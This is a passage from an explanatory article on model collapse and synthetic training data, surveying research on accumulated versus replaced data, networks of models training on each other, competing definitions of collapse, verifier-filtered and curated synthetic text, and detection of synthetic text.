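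In this example, the widely quoted 1% share of synthetic data puts the floor at 0.0001, and the two parts of the error become equal only at 100,000 observations. Below that size, the synthetic data make little difference, so the effect is hard to foresee from a small trial. A developer could test a 1% mixture on 1,000 observations, see almost no harm, and reach the floor only after scaling up.

The two groups reached different conclusions because they judged collapse by different standards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next. The error in the accumulated column of the table never passes 0.19, so by this standard there is no collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether a larger dataset keeps reducing error as real data would. The same column shows collapse by that standard, since by the hundredth generation its error is more than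 180 times that of the all-real dataset.

The all-real dataset is a fair comparison if a developer could get more human writing. Otherwise, the alternative is to train on the existing real data alone, and adding synthetic data can then be useful. For example, 100 real observations give an error of about 0.11. Adding 100 synthetic ones from a good source, with a *c*² of 0.01, lowers the error to about 0.055, according to the full version of Dohmatob and colleagues' formula. The synthetic observations help because their source is much closer to the truth than a model trained on only 100 real ones. This is roughly the situation in distillation from a much better model.

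The evidence from language models is weaker than the mathematics. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million stories that imitates TinyStories, mixed with stories generated by another GPT-2 model. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau eventually, but they did not observe this in the GPT-2 models. They did observe it in simpler networks trained on images of handwritten digits. BabiStories was generated by a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, so neither group tested its claims about language on human writing.

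Larger models did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better than smaller ones with fewer than 10 billion tokens but worse with more than 30 billion, apparently because they then learned the faults of the synthetic text more thoroughly.

Giving synthetic data less weight in training did not solve the problem either. In the regression model, with enough data, the best weight for low-quality synthetic data is close to zero, which amounts to discarding them. Repeatedly using the real data to generate better synthetic data restored the normal rate of improvement, but the resulting models were still worse than ones trained on the real data alone. Both methods also require the developer to know which data are real. This is often unclear on the web, so the researchers recommend preserving and labelling human data.

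The theory does not necessarily apply to every use of synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on natural text mixed with model-rephrased text did not worsen performance at foreseeable scales, although synthetic textbooks often did. Rephrased text keeps much of what a person wrote, so its equivalent of *c*² may be small.

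### One outside observation in every generation

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found in *Lost in Retraining* that, for some simple models, adding one outside data point in every generation is enough to stop the error from growing, even without keeping all the original data. News coverage often described the finding as one data point preventing collapse, omitting that the loop needs one in every generation. *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, published a later version of the paper in May 2026, with Di Sarra as a fourth author.

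The researchers studied exponential families, a class of models that includes the bell curve and many other textbook distributions. Fitting such a model requires only a few averages from the data. One of their examples is the Ising model, a physicist's model of magnets. In its simplest form, it is equivalent to a set of coins with the same bias. The software simulates tossing ten coins 50 times, estimates the bias from the results, simulates tossing new coins with that bias, and repeats.

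Without outside data, the bias drifts randomly until the coins always land heads or always land tails. A word's frequency also drifts randomly in such a loop.

The researchers then added one fixed set of tosses, with two heads and eight tails, to the data in every generation. The simulation ran for ten million generations without collapsing. This protection works however much synthetic data there is. Doubling the synthetic data halves the influence of the fixed tosses, but it also halves the variance of the random drift in each generation, so the balance between the two stays the same.

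A model can avoid collapse in this sense and still be inaccurate. Another example in the paper is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts such as the number of emails received in an hour. If the true average is 4 and each generation includes one real count, the paper's formula implies that the estimated average keeps varying around 4 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is as imprecise as an average of two real counts, even if each generation also contains a million synthetic ones.

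A prior, an assumption built into the training method about which parameter values are plausible, can sometimes replace the outside observation. A prior prevented collapse in the Ising model. In the Poisson example, the prior the researchers tried did not stop the average from falling to zero, but one outside observation per generation did.

These models have one or a few adjustable numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime. Marsili called the process "simple and stylised" in an announcement by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. A King's College London press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, more ambitiously presents the result as a foundation for principles that will be vital in building future AI. But Moore-Colyer writes in a Live Science article, *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing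 themselves*, that the next step is to test the idea on larger and more complex models. The result does not yet show that a company could protect a language model by adding one human-written page to its training data.

### Models that learn from one another

In the cases discussed so far, each model has learned from its own predecessors. A model trained on web data is likely to learn from its competitors' output too, which may contain something new to it.

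In *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) tested this at Duke University. They fine-tuned one copy of a language model on science questions and another on grade-school maths problems. Both copies also learned from a shared collection of books. Each model then wrote text in response to prompts from its own subject, and the researchers pooled the results. In every later generation, they fine-tuned both models on 12,500 examples, drawn from the original data, the pool or an equal mixture of the two.

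The table shows the loss for Llama 3.2 models with a billion weights. Lower is better.

| Test | First generation | Final generation, original data only | Final generation, half synthetic | Final generation, all synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

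With a half-synthetic mixture, each model became much better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. Training only on the original data made each model worse at the other's subject, probably because it specialised too narrowly. Training only on synthetic text damaged the maths model most, raising its loss on maths from 1.2 to 1.9 and so doubling its perplexity. The researchers found broadly similar patterns with an older model, with a larger Llama model and with three models instead of two.

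The regression theory in the same paper explains how this can work. If a model's own data contain no information about some inputs, the model cannot learn their effects from those data, however long it trains. Another model's output can supply the missing information, even though neither developer shares any real data. Information from a company's private dataset can therefore reach its competitors through its model's public output, which the company may not have intended.

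The exchange also made the models more alike. Vu and colleagues compared the meanings of the two models' answers on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. Similarity on science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the half-synthetic mixture but fell slightly, to 0.70, with only original data. On passages from the books, it rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the mixture and to 0.59 without any synthetic text, so the shared books explain part of the convergence there. A developer who tested only for accuracy would see the benefit of the exchange but miss this drawback, which can be detected only by comparing the model with somebody else's.

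The experiment was small, and all the new data in each generation were synthetic, whereas a real web scrape would include new human writing. The models also started with usefully different specialities. Two general-purpose models trained on much the same web pages would presumably benefit less from training on each other's output.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked how many different models are best when the total amount of data is fixed. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round of training, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it again. A model on its own therefore always received its own text, while models in a group received mostly text by other models.

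The single model was best at first, because it had all the real articles to learn from, but it deteriorated rapidly. Sixteen models started badly and improved over the ten rounds. Four models gave the lowest average perplexity over the ten rounds, with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. With a larger OPT model of 350 million weights, the single model deteriorated even more and the best number of models rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real articles in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but several models were still better in the long run.

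Hodel and West suggest that a model gains from text that is closer to the truth than the model itself is. Its own output rarely is, but another model's output may be, on topics that the other model learned better. This would be encouraging for a web with many different models, but the similarity Vu and colleagues measured suggests that the differences may shrink as models learn from one another.

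A simpler explanation for part of the result is that each of the 16 models received only a sixteenth of the text, so it had far less training in each round and fewer chances to absorb errors. Hodel and West concluded from further tests that neither this nor any other single factor could fully explain the differences. Their main experiment also used beam search, which Drayson and colleagues showed causes unusually severe deterioration. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 again narrowed the gap without changing the overall pattern. The results support the idea that variety among models slows the decline, but they are not a recommendation to use four models in the real world.

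### How one link can affect a whole network

In both experiments, every model learned from every other. In practice, some developers train on a particular competitor's output, others only on their own data, and others on whatever data they find. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) shows which models collapse in any such arrangement.

The researchers draw the models as points and add an arrow from A to B if B trains on A's output. A source is stable if it never changes, such as a supply of real data or an old model that nobody retrains. They divide each model's error by the error it would have if it had trained on the same amount of real data, and say that a model collapses if this ratio grows without limit as the rounds continue.

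A model collapses if it keeps retraining and no chain of arrows connects it to a stable source, because its random errors build up and nothing corrects them. Every model that its arrows lead to, directly or through other models, also collapses. The remaining models do not collapse.

One of the paper's examples has a source of real data, numbered 1, and four models, numbered 2 to 5. Models 3, 4 and 5 train only on one another's output, so all three collapse. Model 2 trains on real data from source 1 and on the output of model 5. It collapses too, even if nearly all of its data are real. The real data in its training set cannot correct model 5's errors, because model 5 receives no data from source 1 or model 2. By contrast, when a single model trains on its own output and a steady supply of real data, the real data correct its errors before it passes them on.

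The formula for strong model collapse helps to explain this. If 10% of a model's data come from another model, it inherits about 1% of that model's squared error. This is harmless while the other model's error is small, but if that error grows forever, the inherited error does too, though it may take a long time to matter. In the housing example, the error of a model that learns only from its own output grows by 0.11 in each generation. A second model that got 10% of its data from the first would need about 100 generations to inherit an error of 0.11, which is the error it would have anyway from training on 100 real houses.

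The outcome can depend on whether one model trains on another's output. In another example, model 1 never changes and four other models learn from it, directly or indirectly. Model 3 also receives real data. None of the models collapses. But when model 1 starts to retrain on the output of model 2, which learns only from model 1, the two form a closed loop and all five models collapse, including model 3, even though it still receives real data.

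Wu and colleagues proved the rule for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods, and their experiments on small image datasets supported it. The proof assumes that the arrows never change and that each model always takes at least a minimum share of its data from each of its sources. Large developers regularly collect new human writing, so few of their models are likely to be completely cut off from real data. This kind of collapse is more likely to start among small models that learn only from one another's output.

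A developer who knew the whole network could foresee the result by tracing the arrows, but developers usually know only what is in their own training sets. The developer of model 2 could check its training data, find that 90% came from people and reasonably consider the data safe. To discover the problem, they would need to know what model 5 had trained on, and what its sources had trained on.

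## Eight meanings of "model collapse"

The two groups who seemed to disagree about accumulated data were using different definitions of collapse, which is common in the field. In March 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reported in *Position* that they had found eight definitions in 28 publications on model collapse. Many of the publications never defined the term explicitly, and some used more than one definition.

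Three of the eight meanings concern a model's error on real data, four the distribution of its output, and one how much it improves with more data. The table illustrates each with a model that writes recipes. The last column gives Schaeffer and colleagues' verdict on the house-price regression loop.

| Concerns | "Model collapse" means that | Example | Does the regression loop collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
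| Error | Error rises catastrophically | The model can no longer predict real recipes at all | Only if data are replaced |
| Error | Error is higher than with real data alone, by any amount | Perplexity is 20.1 instead of 20 | Yes, either way |
| Error | Error grows without limit | Perplexity rises in every generation and never levels off | Only if data are replaced |
| Output | Variety shrinks towards zero | Almost every recipe is the same tomato soup | No |
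| Output | Whole groups vanish or merge | Desserts disappear, or blend with soups | No |
| Output | Rare items disappear | Soups and desserts survive, but congee is gone | No |
| Output | Invented items appear | The model explains how to fry a lampshade | No |
| Additional data | More data help less than real data would | Doubling the dataset used to cut error by 10% and now cuts it by 1% | Yes, either way |

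The same regression loop therefore collapses under four definitions if new data replace the old, and under two if the data accumulate. The first definition is also vague, because researchers often don't say how large a rise counts as catastrophic.

### An average that hides the typical run

Shumailov and colleagues define both early and late collapse by the shape of the output, but their proof that the expected error in the bell-curve loop grows without limit fits a different definition.

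Schaeffer and colleagues split this error into two parts. One is the squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean, and the other depends on the difference in spread. Only the first grows without limit. With 100 samples per generation, its expected value rises by a hundredth of the original variance each time, so after 10,000 generations it is 100 times that variance. They write that the second part goes to zero, but it approaches a positive constant because the fitted spread shrinks toward zero while the original spread stays the same. Their conclusion still holds. Although the tails vanish, the error diverges because the fitted mean drifts away from the true mean.

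Even this describes an average over all possible runs, and most runs look quite different. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated 10,000 runs of a simpler loop in which the mean is known and each generation re-estimates only the variance, from 100 samples. By generation 500, the variance had fallen to 5% or less of its original value in over 70% of the runs. Yet the average squared error was above 12,000, and at least 10,000 of that came from the most extreme run, in which the variance had grown more than 10,000-fold.

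Xu and colleagues define collapse by what happens in a single run, because a developer trains only one sequence of models. A loop collapses if, after enough generations, the model is almost certain to be at least some fixed distance from the truth, however large the original dataset was.

In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Ott (2025) also studied single runs. Ott proved that in the bell-curve loop the mean and variance converge with probability one, although the expected error diverges. By a rough calculation for 100 samples per generation, half of all runs end with a mean within 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean. Ott concludes that this loop avoids collapse in the sense of unlimited error. With a constant sample size, it still collapses in the sense of vanishing variety.

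Single runs are not always more reassuring than averages. Ott proved that in the regression loop with replaced data and at least three inputs, the error grows without limit with probability one. The noise in this loop stays the same size, whereas the bell curve's mean takes smaller and smaller steps as the curve narrows.

### Error that doubled and then levelled off

The second example is a dispute about one graph. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained an image generator on photographs of faces and then on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. The generator's Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

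According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Alemohammad's team considered this result a collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same result that accumulating data avoids collapse and "does not merely delay it", because the error had stopped rising. Both descriptions of the graph are accurate. A doubled error is still a problem for somebody who wants realistic faces, whether or not it keeps growing.

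Part of the disagreement comes from translating one team's term into another's. Alemohammad's team wrote of "MAD" (Model Autophagy Disorder). A footnote in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* acknowledges that MAD means a growing distance from the original data, which need not grow forever. A later paper by Alemohammad and others, *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), uses clearer categories. Error can grow without limit, level off above the first model's error ("mitigated"), or end up no higher than the first model's ("prevented"). The face experiment was a case of mitigation. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), Alemohammad's team found that only a loop with fresh real data avoided degradation.

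Gerstgrasser and colleagues were not entirely consistent either. For their experiments, they defined collapse as error that worsens notably, and avoiding collapse as error that stays bounded, but error can do both. Their face generator got worse even as data accumulated. They described this as slower collapse in one place and counted it as avoided collapse in another.

The confusion continued after the position paper. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) give one loose definition of collapse, a decline in performance as models train on more synthetic data. They then write that collapse is inevitable without real data and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. The first claim fits proofs that variety shrinks to a single output, and the second fits the finding that additional data become less useful. Together, they could easily suggest that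 a little synthetic text will reduce a model to repeating itself.

### How long total collapse takes

Some definitions describe an end state but not when it is reached. In the simple counting model from the second section, the end state is a dataset with only one item left. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the expected number of generations needed to reach it is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original data, which is log *N* for *N* equally common items.

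They cite an estimate that the world has roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text. Taking the model at face value, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. At one model a day, training a trillion would take 2.7 billion years.

The entropy factor probably overstates the time when there are very many different items. Each sample in this model copies one sample from the previous generation, much as a child inherits a gene from a parent. In population genetics, all the copies trace back to a single ancestor after about twice as many generations as the population has members, however varied it was at first. For a quadrillion samples, that is about two quadrillion generations, which is still far too many to worry about.

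This calculation does not apply to rare items. Their survival depends on how many copies the dataset contains and hardly at all on its size. A word that occurs once is about as likely to vanish from a dataset of a quadrillion tokens as from one of a million. A larger dataset makes a word more likely to survive only if it contains more copies of that word.

The calculation also covers only random sampling error, not a consistent bias like that of beam search. Xu and colleagues found that, in a bell-curve loop, the sample size must grow somewhat faster than the generation number to keep an unbiased estimate of the mean near the truth. If each estimate is also biased in the same direction by about as much as its usual random error, the sample size must grow faster than the square of the generation number.

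One of Ott's simulations inadvertently shows that a guarantee of eventual collapse can mean little in practice. Ott proved that the variance vanishes exactly when the sum of 1/*M*ᵢ over all generations is infinite, where *M*ᵢ is the number of samples in generation *i*. The thesis treats sample sizes that grow like *i* log *i* as safe, but the sum is infinite for these too, so collapse is guaranteed. The sum grows so slowly, however, that almost none of the 500 simulated runs had lost their variety after 2,000 generations.

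### A forecast for large models

To judge which kinds of collapse threaten the largest models, Schaeffer and colleagues listed five conditions that a realistic study should meet:

- Developers use more and more computing power for pretraining.
- Datasets grow. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.
- Better filtering and better models raise the quality of the data.
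- Synthetic data accumulate alongside old and new real data.
- The share of real data falls, though perhaps not to zero.

They then gave more weight to studies that came closer to these conditions. They published no numerical weights, so their forecast is a judgement. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error. They do expect models to lose some rare items and some larger groups, but they don't know how many or how quickly. Synthetic data may also change how much models gain from additional data, in ways nobody can yet specify.

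The authors had a stake in the first prediction. Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, and both worked with Kazdan on *Collapse or Thrive*, so some of the studies they consider most realistic are their own. They also applied the same standard to other reassuring results. For example, they gave little weight to a proof of stability by Bertrand and colleagues (2023) because it assumes that each model starts from its predecessor's weights, and they knew of no leading model trained that way.

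Independent work supports the first prediction, at least for bell curves. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a loop in which every new batch mixes real and synthetic samples that nobody can tell apart. They required the estimates to return to the true distribution, which is a stricter test than bounded error. Each round's new real samples make up some fraction of the whole dataset, and the model passes the test exactly when the sum of these fractions over all rounds is infinite.

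With equal batches and a constant real share *r*, the sum behaves like *r* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), so any real share above zero is enough. The share can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/log *t*, where *t* is the round, passes the test, but one that falls like 1/√*t* fails.

But recovery can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the mean falls at the best possible rate, and halving the squared error takes about twice as many rounds. Under their model, it takes about 32 times as many when 90% of each batch is synthetic.

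The prediction about rare items is harder to test. When Schaeffer and colleagues wrote, they knew of no work on how accumulating data affects the loss of variety or rare items. Ott has since shown that accumulation preserves variety in the bell-curve loop. With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original. But a bell curve has no separate rare items, such as words or diseases, to lose. The face generator in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* is a closer comparison, and it seemed to stop producing glasses even though the real photographs stayed in the dataset. Developers have had a published warning since March 2025 that rare content may disappear while average error looks fine, so they could foresee this kind of loss even if they couldn't predict which items would go.

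Schaeffer and colleagues list several objections to their own argument and call them valid, but do not answer them in detail. One is that they consider only pretraining. This limits the forecast considerably, because a small developer who repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its latest outputs may be replacing the old data.

The list of eight definitions is also incomplete. It omits "collapse to uniformity", which *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* had already mentioned, and the single-run definition came two months later.

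The last objection is that caution may be worth its drawbacks, because a web full of poor synthetic text could hold back future models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading companies have already stored large amounts of human writing from before such text was common. These archives protect the words and facts they contain, but they lack newer information, such as facts about a disease discovered last year.

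## Synthetic text that is selected and checked

In most of the loops described so far, models trained on their predecessors' output without any selection or checking. Developers who add synthetic text on purpose usually have a model rewrite human text, or they generate many outputs and keep only those that pass a check or that people prefer. Training on such text often improves a model, but it also has side effects that may not show up in average scores.

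### Rewritten web pages and invented textbooks

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-weight model, produced the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clear, encyclopedia-like English, rewriting them as questions and answers, or writing new textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages.

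Each training set was entirely natural, entirely synthetic, or a mixture with one third or two thirds synthetic text. The researchers measured how well each model predicted other English text. They then used about 400 of the models to search more finely for the best share of synthetic text.

| Synthetic text | Used alone | Mixed with web text | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in clear English | No better than web text | Much better than web text | About 30% |
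| Pages as questions and answers | No better than web text | Much better than web text | About 50% for small models and datasets, nearer 30% for larger ones |
| Textbooks | Notably worse than web text | One third beat web text after about 20 billion tokens, but two thirds did worse | Often under 5% for small models and datasets, more for larger ones |

With large datasets, a model trained on a mixture containing one third rewritten pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than a model trained only on web text. The researchers also projected that the lowest achievable loss would be lower for every mixture containing synthetic text than for web text alone.

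Dohmatob and colleagues' theory implies the opposite, that the floor rises with the synthetic share, but their formula assumes that the real data follow exactly the rule on which the model is tested. Unfiltered web pages match the test texts imperfectly, so they may have a lasting error of their own, and rewriting them may remove more error than it adds. The mismatch may lie in how clearly the pages are written. It is not in word frequencies, because Common Crawl's were the closest to those of the tests. The projected floors are also extrapolations from fairly small models.

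Training on the textbooks, which took only their topics from human pages, gave results closer to what the theory predicts. A developer could have foreseen that invented text is riskier than rewritten text, but would have needed trial runs to find a safe share of synthetic text. Small trials could still have misled the developer, because the best share changed with the size of the model and dataset.

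A larger generator did not necessarily produce more useful text. Text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from a 70-billion-parameter version was no better than the 8-billion model's, and its clear-English pages were worse. All these results come from a single round of training, and the researchers judged the trained models mainly by loss.

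### What the average score leaves out

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used benchmark questions instead. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, they trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, usually half of them synthetic, and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests. Training on the best web dataset gave a score of 13.8. Mixing high-quality web text with an equal amount of pages rewritten as maths problems raised it to 15.3. Pages rewritten as tables gave 14.8, and tutorials gave 14.3. Training on the tutorials alone, without web text, gave 12.3.

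When the researchers varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, they got the best results at 60% to 80%, at least twice the share that Meta's study favoured. The two studies used different tests, which probably explains part of the gap. Many benchmarks, like much of the rewritten text, consist of questions and answers. The Hugging Face researchers warn against mistaking data that merely resemble a benchmark's format for better training data.

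Models trained on the rewritten formats did worse than the best web-trained model on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The model trained on the table format, for example, scored 7.7 on HellaSwag, against 9.3 for the one trained on web text, but large gains in reading comprehension more than made up for this in its average score.

Another side effect involved what the researchers call template collapse. When they asked Qwen 3, a Chinese model, for maths problems with solutions, all 1,000 outputs they examined contained both. Only 68% of the outputs from Hugging Face's own SmolLM2 had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.6 across the four formats, compared with 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

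In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs opened with the same label, "Problem:", while SmolLM2's outputs had 1,897 different openings. The researchers attribute Qwen 3's weaker results to this uniformity, although SmolLM2 had been fine-tuned on rewriting tasks, which may have helped. A developer who read the outputs one at a time would probably have chosen Qwen 3, but counting the openings would have revealed the repetition before training.

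*It's All Training* (2026) makes the boldest case for synthetic text. The AI company Pleias and its academic partners trained models without any web pages. They expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A model with 600 million weights trained on SYNTH beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 11 to 17 percentage points, even after the other two were given extra fine-tuning on answering questions.

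The Pleias researchers made 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because they expected a model trained only on confident answers to answer every question confidently. Their models lagged on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of source articles.

SYNTH's advantage over human text also depends on the comparison. In Hugging Face's tests, it scored 10.0, below both the best web dataset and a high-quality selection of web pages at 11.8. Hugging Face and Pleias used different tests and model sizes, and Pleias did not train a matching model on either of those web datasets. Pleias's results show that a small model can learn a lot from carefully planned synthetic text, but not that such text is generally better than web text.

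Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team trained four of them on the same 22 trillion tokens, and its software produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. If the shared dataset includes each synthetic token once, about 45% of it is synthetic. The team released the data and the software that produced it, so outsiders can look for problems that the developers missed.

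*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effort for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Both models did well on benchmarks, so training with a large share of synthetic text can work, at least for one round.

### What a check adds

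A model that trains on its own unchecked answers learns nothing new about which of them are right, but a check can supply that information. If a developer runs generated code and discards whatever fails, the remaining examples reflect how the code behaves. Proof-checking software can do the same for mathematics, and comparison with a source document can do it for facts. The result of each check is a small outside observation, like the fixed coin tosses that kept the Ising model from collapsing.

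Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, measured how much checking can improve a model's answers. They trained a model on 200,000 solved examples to find the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a calculation whose answers are easy to verify. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When beam search produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. But choosing the candidate that the model rated most probable gave only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities did not reliably identify the accurate answers.

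The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. Even 10 million unchecked synthetic examples, 50 times the original number, produced a model worse than the first. When the researchers kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues also worked out how good the verifier must be. Suppose that a generator answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong with probability *p*. The verifier keeps a right answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple model learns whichever kind of answer is in the majority after the check. Right answers are in the majority if (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, which is the same as:

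*p* < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The right-hand side is the breakdown point, the highest error rate that the verifier can handle:

| Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no check) | 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A verifier can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful, if it is good enough for the generator. In theory, the new model's accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% as the error rate falls below the breakdown point, but real models change more gradually. The eigenvalue generator was wrong about 80% of the time, so according to the formula, a verifier that kept every right answer could keep at most a quarter of the wrong ones. But the new model outperformed its generator even when the verifier kept slightly over half of them, probably because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another and do not form a consistent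 majority.

In simulations with a weak verifier, models trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more, so the results of a small trial could be misleading here too.

A stronger model is not automatically a better verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of selecting summaries for training:

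- **Comparison with the professional summaries** worked best. A model trained on the top eighth of the synthetic summaries even beat one trained on all the professional ones.
- **Llama 2's own probabilities** also helped, apparently by favouring articles that were easy to learn from.
- **Llama 3's probabilities** were about as useful as random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2.

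The best method needs the human summaries that synthetic data are supposed to replace. The more capable model was not the better judge, but a developer without those summaries might reasonably assume that it was. They would need to test its choices against at least some human-checked examples to discover the mistake.

A verifier cannot restore content that the generator has stopped producing. For example, it can reject poisonous recipes, but it cannot supply recipes for congee if the model never writes them. Checking can also reduce variety, because if unusual but correct solutions fail the check more often than standard ones, the unusual ones become rarer in each round.

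### Selection as a hidden goal

Many choices have no right answer. The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and users pick the ones they want in higher resolution. The JourneyDB dataset contains these chosen pictures. A model trained on them learns what Midjourney can draw and also what its users like, even if nobody intended to teach it that.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, describe the effect mathematically. In each round, a model produces several candidates, somebody picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. Each output *x* has a score *r*(*x*), and the chance of picking it from a group is proportional to e^*r*(*x*). With a very large number of candidates, the next model gives *x* the probability:

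new probability = old probability × e^*r*(*x*) / (average of e^*r* over all outputs)

Suppose that a model writes half its answers in a chatty style and half in a formal one, and that people choose the chatty answer twice as often when they see one of each. The odds of chatty to formal double in every round. After five rounds they are 32 to 1, so 97% of the answers are chatty. With fewer candidates, people often see only one style and have no real choice, so the change is slower:

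| Rounds | Chatty answers, 2 candidates | 4 candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 83% | 89% |
| 5 | 86% | 94% | 97% |

Even if a third of the people choosing answers prefer formal ones in every round, formal answers almost disappear. Like the bias of beam search, this drift changes the text much faster than random sampling error does.

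The process is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method in which the scores reflect people's ratings and developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by e^(*r*(*x*)/β), where *r*(*x*) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales them. After *t* rounds of selection with many candidates, the multiplier is e^(*t* × *r*(*x*)), so five rounds are equivalent to training with a β of one fifth. A developer chooses β, but selection on the web can continue without anyone deciding how far it should go.

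A selection rule that seems neutral can still favour some kinds of output over others. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and animals. In each round, they generated 50,000 pictures and kept 2,500, favouring those that an automatic classifier could label with confidence. The rule did not mention any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Over ten rounds, the proportions of the classes became increasingly unequal. The researchers could predict that confidence would rise, but they would have had to examine the classifier's scores for each class to predict which ones would grow.

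Adding real data limits the drift. When two thirds of the training data were real, the classes stayed roughly equal, but average confidence still rose. In the example of the two writing styles, if half of each training set is human text split equally between the styles and the rest is selected from very many candidates, the chatty share settles at about 64% instead of approaching 100%. It stays above 50% because selection still favors the chatty style.

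Real data offers less protection against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports similar experiments in which an attacker influenced the selection. Adding real data pulled the generated pictures back towards the original mixture, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

Developers can calculate the direction of the drift in advance if they know how people choose outputs, but those who collect the chosen outputs from the web may not know that anyone selected them. ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, described in a later section, are an example of a habit that spread through reused outputs.

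### Removing unwanted synthetic text

Developers can also try to filter out synthetic text that they did not ask for. If a third of a web crawl is synthetic, and a detector catches 72% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of human text (the rates used earlier for Open Pangram), about 12% of the remaining text is still synthetic.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring a whole collection of text before training instead of judging each document separately. Their software measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly word sequences become rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Synthetic text tends to have fewer rare sequences, and the models tend to disagree less about it. The score is the distance between the collection's measurements and those of text written before chatbots were common, allowing for the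 normal variation in each measure and the overlap between them.

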